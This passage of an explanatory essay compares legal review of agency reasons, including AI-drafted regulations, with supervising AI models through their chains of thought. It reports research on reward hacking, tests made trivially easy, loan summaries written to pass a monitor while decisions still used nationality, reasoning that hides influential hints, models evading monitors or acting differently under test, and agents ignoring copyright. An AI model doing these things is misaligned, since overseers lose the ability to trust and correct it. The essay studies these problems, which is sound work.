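There is little evidence on whether people must write the first draft themselves. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI system's analysis did no better than those who saw it first. But a diagnosis is much shorter than the explanation of a rule, which has to fit hundreds of claims together. An official who spends ten hours questioning a model's draft may think harder than one who spends ten hours typing standard paragraphs. Dooling's argument is most convincing against officials who sign an AI-written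 draft after a few minutes.

### Two plans for faster rules

In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained slides from DOGE, the cost-cutting unit behind the cancelled humanities grants. In them, DOGE proposed using an AI tool to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and mark about 100,000 for elimination by January 2026, according to an excerpt in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. Dooling recounts that DOGE planned for 7% of the human involvement the work would otherwise need, with lawyers spending 30 minutes on each proposed rule and each final rule.

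At 250 words a minute, a lawyer could read about 7,500 words in half an hour, or roughly 15 to 20 pages, without checking anything. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that final rules often run to hundreds of pages. Thirty minutes might be enough for a short repeal of an obsolete rule, but not for a repeal that affects people's safety. If each of the 100,000 regulations needed its own proposed and final rule, at 30 minutes each, the lawyers' part would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 lawyers.

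The Express Tribune's *DOGE deploys AI to target thousands of federal regulations* reports that, according to the slides, the housing department was already using the tool. The January deadline has passed, and there is no sign that the government came close to the target. Revell's (2026) *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* reports that the government's regulatory plan for 2026 aims at 702 rules. The two totals may count different things, since one rule can contain many separate requirements, but the difference is very large. By February 2026, Ascher was calling DOGE "erstwhile".

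The Department of Transportation has a similar plan. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department wanted to draft new rules with its own version of Gemini, Google's language model. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. A rule could then go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, according to people who attended, the presenter said Gemini could do 80–90% of the work and called most of the explanatory text in the department's rules "word salad". Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one attendee recalled that it lacked the actual regulatory text.

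According to meeting notes, Zerzan said the department did not need even a very good rule. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone." This is close to what Stephenson's theory predicts when records become easy to produce, because an agency can issue rules that it would not have considered worth months of work.

By then, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Zerzan described the department as the "point of the spear", but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it marketing. Outsiders may not be able to tell which later rules Gemini drafted. Other parts of government seem to use AI more modestly in rulemaking. An August 2026 report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* found several agencies using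 or testing it, mostly to handle public comments. Former officials warned in the report that courts might overturn the resulting rules.

Ascher, who argued with Lewis that officials may not rubber-stamp a model's choice, thinks staff must independently confirm that a draft's reasoning is complete and reliable. This could take about as much human effort as an ordinary rule does. His argument is untested, but if he is right, an agency that uses AI for drafting would save little of the time that Zerzan hoped to save, even though its staff would write much less.

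### Compliance in form only

Companies were satisfying legal tests with paperwork long before language models existed. US law often treats a company more leniently if it has an effective compliance programme, which typically includes a code of conduct, training and a way to report problems. Outsiders can easily confirm that these exist, but finding out whether they work is much harder. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) found little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct and argued that many were largely for show.

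In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies without considering whether these prevented discrimination. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because employers adopt a procedure that others have, and judges come to regard it as what a law-abiding employer does.

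Courts could come to treat long, polite replies to public comments in the same way. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026) quotes Aida's argument that the Administrative Procedure Act may err by "treating the written word as a proxy for intellectual engagement". The proxy worked well enough when someone had to read a comment to answer it.

The research on compliance suggests asking what a procedure changes. Suppose an agency publishes careful replies to every significant comment on 50 proposed rules but doesn't alter any of the rules. The proposals may all have been excellent, but a judge would have some reason to doubt that anyone had considered the comments. The agency could respond by making a few trivial changes to each rule, so a judge would also need to look at what changed.

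Challengers can attack an agency's written reasons sentence by sentence, whereas an employer can defend its compliance programme by pointing to a complaints hotline, without showing what happened to any particular complaint.

### What cheap drafting makes possible

Some agencies fail to give adequate reasons because they don't have enough staff. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down a workplace safety rule that set exposure limits for 428 air contaminants because the agency had not properly explained the risk from each one. The court accepted that the agency lacked the resources to do this but still required it. If each explanation took a specialist two weeks, the job would take one person more than 16 years. If a model drafted the explanations and the specialist needed a day to check each, it would take less than two years. The agency might then have protected workers from hundreds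 of chemicals much sooner, at least where the necessary studies existed.

Staffing is also a problem at the Department of Transportation. ProPublica reports that the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, in about a year. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher expects the next administration to have a lot to do and fewer people to do it. He would let agencies use language models much as they use junior employees, with real review by managers. He argues that agencies should generate only as much text as their staff can evaluate, and should not use a model where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can easily check that a rule is consistent with one precedent, but not that it is consistent with all of them.

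An agency can ease this limit by testing a model on past work. Ascher suggests having it summarise the comments on old rules and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis. If the model found 990 of 1,000 significant comments in such a test, staff would know roughly how many to expect it to miss. That could still be too many, since a court can strike down a rule over one unanswered comment.

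A model can also raise objections that nobody at the agency had considered. If asked for alternatives, it would almost certainly have listed the airbags-only rule that the officials in *State Farm* failed to discuss. Ascher warns that models tend to adopt their users' premises. He recommends telling models to look for counterarguments before they reach a conclusion, and showing reviewers the prompts as well as the output. Agencies may still be reluctant to ask for objections, because a strong one left unanswered in their files would be very useful to a challenger.

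Courts can still review the substance of the reasons. Ascher points out that an AI-written rule can be challenged like any other if it ignores an important problem or contradicts the evidence. After the humanities grants ruling, an agency is unlikely to avoid such a challenge by blaming the software.

AI also makes this checking easier. Stephenson's theory is most useful when judges cannot follow the substance, but a challenger could now use a model to compare 3,000 citations with their sources overnight. If it found 40 that did not support the agency's claims, a judge could read those 40 and would learn more about the rule from them than from the length of the record.

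Such checks work well for citations, arithmetic and missing alternatives, but much less well when a decision depends on how to weigh safety against cost. An agency could ask a model for the best case for keeping a safety rule and the best case for repealing it, and get two accurate, well-argued statements that a court would accept. The reasons in the one it published could be sound and still have played no part in the choice.

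## Supervising AI systems by their reasoning steps

The reasons a language model writes may not be the real ones, just as an agency's published reasons may not be. Most current models write out their working before answering a hard question, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Developers can train or check a model by judging only its final result (outcome-based supervision) or by judging the steps it takes (process-based supervision). Judging the steps could catch a bad method before it produces a bad result, but only if someone can tell good steps from bad ones. It also reveals much less about the model if the written steps did not produce the answer.

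### Scoring one solution both ways

Suppose 16 of a school's 64 pupils cycle there, and a model has to work out what fraction that is. It writes:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 on the top with the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4.
3. So a quarter of the pupils cycle.

The answer is right, but the second step is wrong because digits don't cancel like that. If 15 of 54 pupils cycled, cancelling the 5s would also give 1/4, but the correct answer is 5/18.

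*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simple reward rule for each method. In plain notation:

outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0

process reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores for the first and second steps, and T is the number of steps. Under the outcome rule, the cycling solution earns 1, the same as a flawless one. Its score under the process rule depends on how people label steps. One common convention treats every step from the first mistake onwards as wrong. Under that convention, if each correct step is worth 1, the solution earns 1 out of 3. Training on the outcome rule would make the model more likely to cancel digits in future, and training on the process rule would make it less likely.

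The outcome rule takes little work to apply wherever software can check the answer, but when a 20-step solution fails, the reward doesn't show which step went wrong. The process rule identifies the faulty step, but someone has to read every line.

### The case for judging steps

The research organisation Ought made an early case for process-based supervision. Its *The spectrum* (2022) argues that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted AI systems that people could trust for the same kind of reason, and gave two main arguments. First, for some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects decades ahead, nobody can wait for the outcome. Second, a capable system trained on an outcome measure will eventually find ways to raise the measure without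 doing what people wanted.

Ought also conceded that training a whole system on outcomes nearly always gives better results on any single metric. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had already abandoned more structured systems for that reason.

Later that year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two methods on primary-school maths problems. They counted final-answer errors separately from reasoning errors, meaning wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. Human annotators found the reasoning errors by marking the first major mistake in each solution.

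A model rewarded only for right answers got 23.5% of its final answers wrong, and a model trained to imitate solutions written by people got 22.3% wrong. But 19.8% of the first model's right answers contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% of the second's. In 1,000 problems, the first model would give about 151 right answers with a hidden mistake and the second about 89. The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to see an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

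Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores another model's work, using only information about whether final answers were right. The most surprising result was that its scores matched people's judgments of the individual steps better than they matched the correctness of the final answers. Training a solver against this reward model reduced reasoning errors to 5.5%, not far from the 3.8% of the best method based on human step labels. So for easy maths, at least, outcome data was enough to train a model that scored steps fairly well.

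OpenAI researchers then tried harder problems and far more human feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, because labels on those would improve it most. They trained one reward model on the step labels and another on final answers. A separate model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

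The step-level reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. If it gave the three steps about cycling probabilities of 98%, 5% and 90%, the solution would score about 4%, so one bad step is enough to make the whole score low. If the probabilities were added instead, a long solution with one serious mistake could score higher than a short one with none.

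On 234 questions from recent maths, physics and chemistry exams, the step-level model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-level model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two models were trained on different data, but the step-level method also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process-based supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better.

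Lightman and colleagues' result supports a narrower conclusion, because they used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions and did not train the solver to score well with them. Such training is riskier because it favours any step that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The team also did not know whether its findings would hold outside maths, where it is often less clear what a correct step is.

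### Reasoning models that learn from answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could improve substantially at maths without feedback on its individual reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early version, R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever is rewarded. Software checked its maths answers and ran its code against tests. R1-Zero also had to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Its score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It also began to write longer chains of thought and recheck its work, although nobody had given it examples of this.

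DeepSeek tried step-level reward models early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it dropped them because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness. Training against a learned reward model also led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, and the reward model then needed retraining.

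The resulting reasoning was sometimes hard to read, and R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly reduced performance. It also trained R1 with a safety score that covered the reasoning as well as the answer. So DeepSeek supervised R1's chain of thought to some extent, even though the model is known for outcome-based training.

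Step-level methods are still used to supplement outcome-based training. According to *GRAIL* (2026), step-level reward models outperform answer-level ones on complex benchmarks but remain difficult to scale, largely because of the cost of labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists people, automated judges and rollouts as sources of labels. To label a step by rollout, software completes the solution many times from that point and counts how often the answer is correct.

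Rollouts can score steps without human readers, but they would give the digit-cancelling step a high score, because nearly every completion reaches the correct answer once the model has written 1/4. Each step's label is therefore based entirely on outcomes. People who want process-based supervision for safety reasons should ask how the step scores were produced.

Some newer methods get step scores from outcomes in other ways. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training a judge model only on whether whole solutions were right can also produce a strong judge of individual steps, which fits what Uesato and colleagues saw in 2022. *VeriGate* (2026) assumes that step scores are useful and examines how to add them without losing the reliability of an answer that software can check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026)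 describes how researchers have extended step-level scoring to tasks with images and to agents that act over many turns. Step scores should be especially useful for agents, which may take hundreds of actions before there is any outcome to check.

### Approval in place of results

Scoring each step does not prevent reward hacking if the rewards from later steps also shape the earlier ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to break that link. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it changes what training counts in a step's favour:

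ordinary reinforcement learning: the step's own reward + the expected rewards of all later steps

MONA: the step's own reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing its results. The overseer can be a person or another AI system.

Suppose a model writes a set of tests for a program and then writes the program. Any valid set of tests earns 1 point, and the program earns up to 1 more, in proportion to the share of tests it passes. With thorough tests the program passes 60%, so the total is 1.6. With trivially easy tests it passes all of them, so the total is 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy tests because the reward for the program also counts towards the choice of tests. Under MONA, both sets earn 1 point when the model writes them, so it gains nothing by making them easy. If the overseer also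 rated thorough tests more highly, the model would learn to write those.

Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests that it was never shown.

In another experiment, a model reviewed invented loan applications and was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. It summarised each application, then decided using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. Ordinary training produced summaries that passed the monitor, but the decisions still depended on nationality,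 which the researchers tested by changing only the nationality on an application and running the model again. After training with MONA, nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

Both versions of the loan model received the same scores for the same steps. The MONA version was protected because a good final result could not add to the reward for the summary that led to it. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results, by letting a fixed model finish each case and using its score, the protection disappeared and decisions again depended on nationality. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks like a good idea without learning whether it worked.

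That restriction can keep a system from learning good actions that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. MONA also does not prevent bad behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear, and a model can still be rewarded for making a poor step look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

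### Whether the written steps are the real ones

The faithfulness of a chain of thought is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the answer. Many researchers test it by planting a hint, because asking the model would only produce more text of uncertain faithfulness. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line, such as a remark that a professor prefers C. If the model's answer changes from B to C, the hint has probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the chain of thought mentions it in ten of those cases, the model has disclosed the hint 25% of the time.

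A second method is to cut a chain of thought short or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If someone changed the 1/4 in the cycling example to 1/3 and the model still answered "a quarter", the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises the findings of such tests. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Lanham and colleagues (2023) showed that chains of thought often justify an answer the model reached some other way, much like the after-the-fact rationalisations that *Chenery* excludes from court. Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints for reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, and found that they also rarely mentioned the hints that influenced them.

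A 2026 study by Mirtaheri and Belkin, described in the same summary, suggests that a hint can take effect before a model starts writing its reasoning. They used probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use the hint. In these tests, a probe applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as another language model that had read the whole chain of thought.

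Other recent results are more encouraging. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. In 55.4% of cases the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer it gave the user. In 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A person reading only the answers would therefore have missed the hint about two thirds of the time, compared with about 12% for someone reading the chains of thought. Chen and colleagues found much less disclosure, though different models, hints and rules for counting an acknowledgement could all contribute to the gap.

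Disclosure also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Some of that difference may not be concealment, because a model given a helpful hint might have solved the puzzle without it. But a developer who tested only harmful hints would greatly overestimate how often the model acknowledges hints in general.

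*Lie to Me* also reports a study in which three reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study used only one kind of hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) suggests an explanation. Developers train many ordinary models with a reward model that scores the whole response. If the response mentions that a cue changed the answer, the reward model may score it lower, as if the mention were made up. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not penalize mentioning the cue. Scoring the reasoning during training may therefore make it less faithful.

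Researchers are also trying to check faithfulness without relying on what the model writes. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the model's internal activity into words at each point in the chain of thought, then train a classifier to detect where the written reasoning differs from that activity.

### Keeping chains of thought readable

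An incomplete chain of thought can still give a warning. Models have sometimes written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. In a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations asked developers to protect this source of evidence. They give two reasons why it exists. First, on hard tasks, a model needs the text as working memory. In the usual design, it can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Second, on easier tasks, a model often writes down its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

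Either reason could stop applying. Outcome-based training rewards only the answer, so with enough of it the text might drift away from ordinary language. New designs might let models do more of their reasoning internally. Developers might also shape the reasoning directly, for example by rewarding shorter or more polite chains of thought. Penalising bad thoughts in training can teach a model to hide them without removing them.

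Korbak and colleagues think process-based supervision of a model's reasoning could be worthwhile if it made the model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. They ask developers to measure monitorability (how well an observer can tell from the chain of thought what a model is doing), publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, if a model's reasoning became harder to follow during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version.

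In January 2026, the *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called for standards to measure monitorability and warned that technical and commercial pressures could destroy it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already proposed an inexpensive method, in which a language model rates how legible the reasoning is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers. This method would not detect when a clear and complete argument played no part in producing the answer.

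OpenAI did publish its monitorability measurements when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. It was also better at controlling what the chain of thought contained. On OpenAI's measure of this control, Astra scored 60.9% and Sol 16.1%, according to the news site Forkast. Forkast links Astra's less legible reasoning to a design called recurrent depth, which appears to be the sort of change Korbak and colleagues had warned about. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin,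 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the Korbak paper.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may both behave better and be able to avoid detection, but the second possibility makes the first harder to confirm. If the checks relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that revealed less in it would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can avoid detection comes largely from tests in which it was told to try. The company still concluded that it needs ways to audit models that do not depend on their written reasoning.

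The decline is unlikely to be limited to one model. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control one. Better basic training and some design changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, so models need the text less. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over it. Neither measure captures monitorability exactly, but OpenAI expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

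Developers may be able to slow this down by training models to be monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that such training made models easier to monitor, including those whose monitorability had already deteriorated, and made their reasoning more faithful. This is still process-based supervision, but it rewards reasoning for being informative about what the model will do rather than for looking good. It is unclear whether the improvement would last through further training, or in models that can do most of their reasoning without writing it down.

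## What legal review of reasoning suggests for AI supervision

Judges almost never observe an official's reasoning directly, so they have to decide how far to trust the record. Someone who supervises an AI system by reading its chain of thought has much the same problem. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that courts and legislatures already oversee agencies that know more than they do, by requiring those agencies to follow procedures and give their true reasons. People might oversee advanced AI systems in a similar way.

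### A record or a press release

Courts give more weight to reasons from the time of a decision than to reasons a lawyer supplies later. Brandes points out in *Record Sufficiency* (2026) that a reader can't tell an accurate late record from a rationalisation. A chain of thought does well by this test because the model writes it before the answer. If a user asks the next day why the model gave that answer, the model generates new text, which deserves little trust.

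Writing the reasoning before the answer doesn't prove that the reasoning led to the answer. The experiments with planted hints suggest that a model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, just as an agency may choose a policy before it writes its reasons.

It may help more to ask who the text was written for. In the disputes over the census, the humanities grants and *Subnautica*, the most revealing documents were internal ones not written for a judge. A chain of thought is like those documents if its content has never affected the model's reward. The more a developer rewards reasoning that supervisors like, the more the chain of thought resembles a press release. Task difficulty also matters, because a model is more likely to need the text as working memory on a hard task, and its answer is then more likely to depend on the text.

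*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares a chain of thought to a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why. If an AI agent writes that its plan will empty a customer's account, that is good evidence that it "knew" this would happen. But the paper warns against inferring innocence from a chain of thought that contains nothing incriminating. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 of 1,000 tasks, and its chain of thought reveals 40 of these violations, with no false alarms. A clean chain of thought then lowers the probability of a violation only from 10% to about 6% (60 out of 960).

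O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cite research showing that judges, too, often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions. A model that learned legal reasoning mainly from published opinions would have learned, in part, how judges present decisions they have already made.

### Relying on a model's steps

Under *Howard v. Shay*, relying on an expert requires checking the expert's competence, giving the expert complete information and making sure the reliance is justified. These conditions apply fairly well to a model's reasoning steps. Suppose a hospital's AI agent recommends deleting two million old files. Its chain of thought has three steps: the hospital must keep files for eight years, all of these files are older than that, and no current lawsuit requires any of them.

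The supervisor first tests the agent on past requests to see how well it handles each kind of step. The agent got the age of files right 99% of the time but missed 20% of the lawsuits. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this difference. With separate figures, the supervisor knows to concentrate on the third step.

The chain of thought shows that the agent searched the records department's folders and found no mention of a lawsuit. But the legal department keeps the list of lawsuits, and the agent had no access to it, so this step provides almost no evidence that no lawsuit exists, even though it describes the search correctly. After the supervisor supplies the list, the agent finds 3,000 files that the hospital must keep.

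The supervisor still needs a good reason to rely on the new answer, and reading the steps provides part of it. The supervisor can also add an invented lawsuit to a copy of the list and run the agent again. If the agent still recommends deleting the files that lawsuit covers, the lawsuit step has no effect on the answer, however sensible it looks.

Checking each step can miss a consideration that no step mentions. If the hospital had promised some of the files to cancer researchers, all three steps could be right and the deletion could still be a mistake. The regulators in *State Farm* similarly failed to consider airbags. So a supervisor also has to ask what is missing, which requires some knowledge of the subject.

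### When good-looking records earn rewards

People who reward a record of reasoning can reward only what they see in it. If the writer can produce the visible part with less effort than the careful work it is meant to indicate, the records will improve faster than the decisions. This risk applies both to the reasons given for legal decisions and to the reasoning that AI models are trained to produce.

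Brandes tested how much a format check can catch by making 164 variants of three invented decision records and giving each variant one defect. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record whose entries for the claim, the rule and the way to challenge the decision were empty. More elaborate checks can catch more, but a false record can pass them all. Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule.

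In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

The pressure on a model can be much greater than on an agency, because a developer may score a model's reasoning millions of times, while an agency may defend only a few rules a year in court. Such training can produce misleading text without any intention to deceive. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that developers who aim for high scores on tests of legal compliance may inadvertently steer systems towards violations that are hard to detect.

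The argument is weaker where faking good work is as hard as doing it. For example, a model that can write a proof with no wrong steps has found a proof. The argument is also weaker where the steps shape the answer, because rewarding a model for better steps may then lead it to better answers. It is strongest for decisions such as how to weigh safety against cost, where a reviewer can't easily check the steps, and where length and polish are poor signals of effort because drafting has become easy.

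A court has to judge an agency by its reasons, so the agency will always have an incentive to polish them. A developer has another option, which is to reward only the model's answers and keep the chain of thought as evidence, although this gives up the benefits of correcting bad steps. A reasonable compromise may be to reward the chain of thought for helping an observer predict what the model will do.

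### Running the decision again

A supervisor can come very close to rerunning a model's original decision with one fact changed to see what happens, which no court can do with an official's decision.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) used this method to test whether models' legal verdicts depend on the law they name. In its example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model has to say whether this violated the right to private life and then, on the same facts, whether it violated the ban on torture. A model that applies the law properly would probably answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

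In a test of five models on 30 real human rights cases each, changing the right at issue changed the verdict 31–59% of the time, depending on the model. Rewording the question changed it 14–23% of the time. So the law seems to have affected the verdicts, but part of the effect was probably noise. The lower figures in the first range don't show that the law had no effect on a model's verdicts, because the same facts can violate both rights or neither.

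Sadhu and colleagues also read the models' internal activity at the end of each sentence to estimate when the verdict became fixed. In every case they observed, the model had named the right at issue before that point. But the models usually repeated the question in their opening sentence, so this order is only weak evidence that they used the law. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and outsiders generally can't inspect the internal activity of a company's private model.

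Caputo thinks such methods could eventually give people a fuller guarantee than they have with human agencies. Reruns already offer more than people who challenge an agency can get under the *Morgan* rulings. But a model can give different answers to the same question by chance, so one rerun proves little. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

Training also gives supervisors more power than judges have, and makes their mistakes more serious. A court that overturns a decision sends it back to officials who think much as they did before, whereas training changes the model itself. A judge who accepts a bad reason gets one case wrong, and perhaps sets a precedent that a later court can overrule. Rewarding bad reasons during training can affect every decision the model makes afterwards, and may teach it to write reasoning whose flaws the supervisor can no longer detect.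 Developers therefore have good reason to keep some of their checks out of training.

### AI systems that follow the law

An official who lies under oath can go to prison, and a trustee who neglects a beneficiary may have to pay damages. A model bears no liability, so these penalties have to apply to the people who build and use it.

O'Keefe and colleagues would add legal duties that apply directly to AI agents, without making the agents legal persons. As O'Keefe observes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), legal duties currently apply only to persons, so an AI system has none to follow. The proposal would also require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Human officials sometimes refuse such orders out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but an agent designed only to obey would carry them out.

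Many laws depend on what someone knew or intended. One rule O'Keefe and colleagues suggest is that an agent "knows" any information it is given for a task. This could work for fraud but would be a poor way to enforce a process duty. An agent that received a 900-page file would count as knowing all of it, even if the file had no effect on its decision.

Kolt and colleagues survey the wider field of legal alignment. Researchers in this field try to make AI systems obey legal rules, use lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide systems' reasoning, and borrow legal structures such as fiduciary duties. Kolt and colleagues think the duty to give reasons could be a blueprint for overseeing systems that people can't fully understand, though they say current methods of explaining AI outputs are often unreliable. They treat obeying the law as a minimum standard for AI systems and do not want this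 standard to replace the liability of developers and users.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could place duties on something that isn't a legal person, since claimants in Spain can already sue investment funds that have no legal personality. The greater doubt is whether developers can build agents that obey reliably, because an agent might show only "performative compliance", behaving lawfully in tests and differently once oversight weakens. Hernandez Delgado also argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit needs the contested moral judgment that the proposal was meant to avoid. This second point seems overstated, because precedents and accepted methods of interpretation narrow disagreement about a law's purpose, even though they don't remove it.

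At a workshop described by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, some participants worried that treating agents as legal actors would draw attention away from their developers. Others thought that ruling fairly on whether an agent had breached a duty might require giving it some rights, such as the right to appeal. Perfect obedience could also be unwelcome, because people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the longer-term problem that AI systems may come to shape the laws that govern them.

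Current agents don't follow the law reliably. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents doing commercial work often put the task ahead of copyright law, though explicit instructions to comply greatly reduced violations. When the instructions did not mention copyright, people chose copyrighted works about as often as proprietary models did, but people told to comply did better than every model. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a test closer to what a process duty requires. It tracks everything an agent does to check whether the agent followed the required procedure or only produced a result that looks compliant.

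### A chain of thought as an agency's reasons

The same reasoning steps might help a human body meet its own legal duties. Ping, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, considers whether chain-of-thought prompting could help US agencies comply with the Administrative Procedure Act. A user might give the model a worked example, for instance, or simply add "think step-by-step" to the question. Ping sets three tests for a government AI tool:

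- its decisions must fit the evidence and be no more biased than a human's,
- its explanations must be detailed enough for a person or another model to reproduce the result, at least in theory, and
- those explanations must match the process that actually produced the decision.

Ping concludes that the technique is not ready. A model may reason well and then depart from that reasoning at the end, and a chain of thought can make invented facts harder to detect. Current models make fewer mistakes than the early ones, so the first test is now easier to pass, but the third remains difficult.

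The third test may also be stricter than the law, because *Chenery* concerns the agency's own reasons. If officials check a model's argument and adopt a rule because the argument persuades them, that argument becomes their reason, even if the model reached its answer some other way. Faithfulness matters much more if they adopt the rule because the model recommended it. The agency's real reason is then its trust in the model, which it has to defend. Ascher and Lewis would expect the agency to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it validated the output, and why it considers the results reliable.

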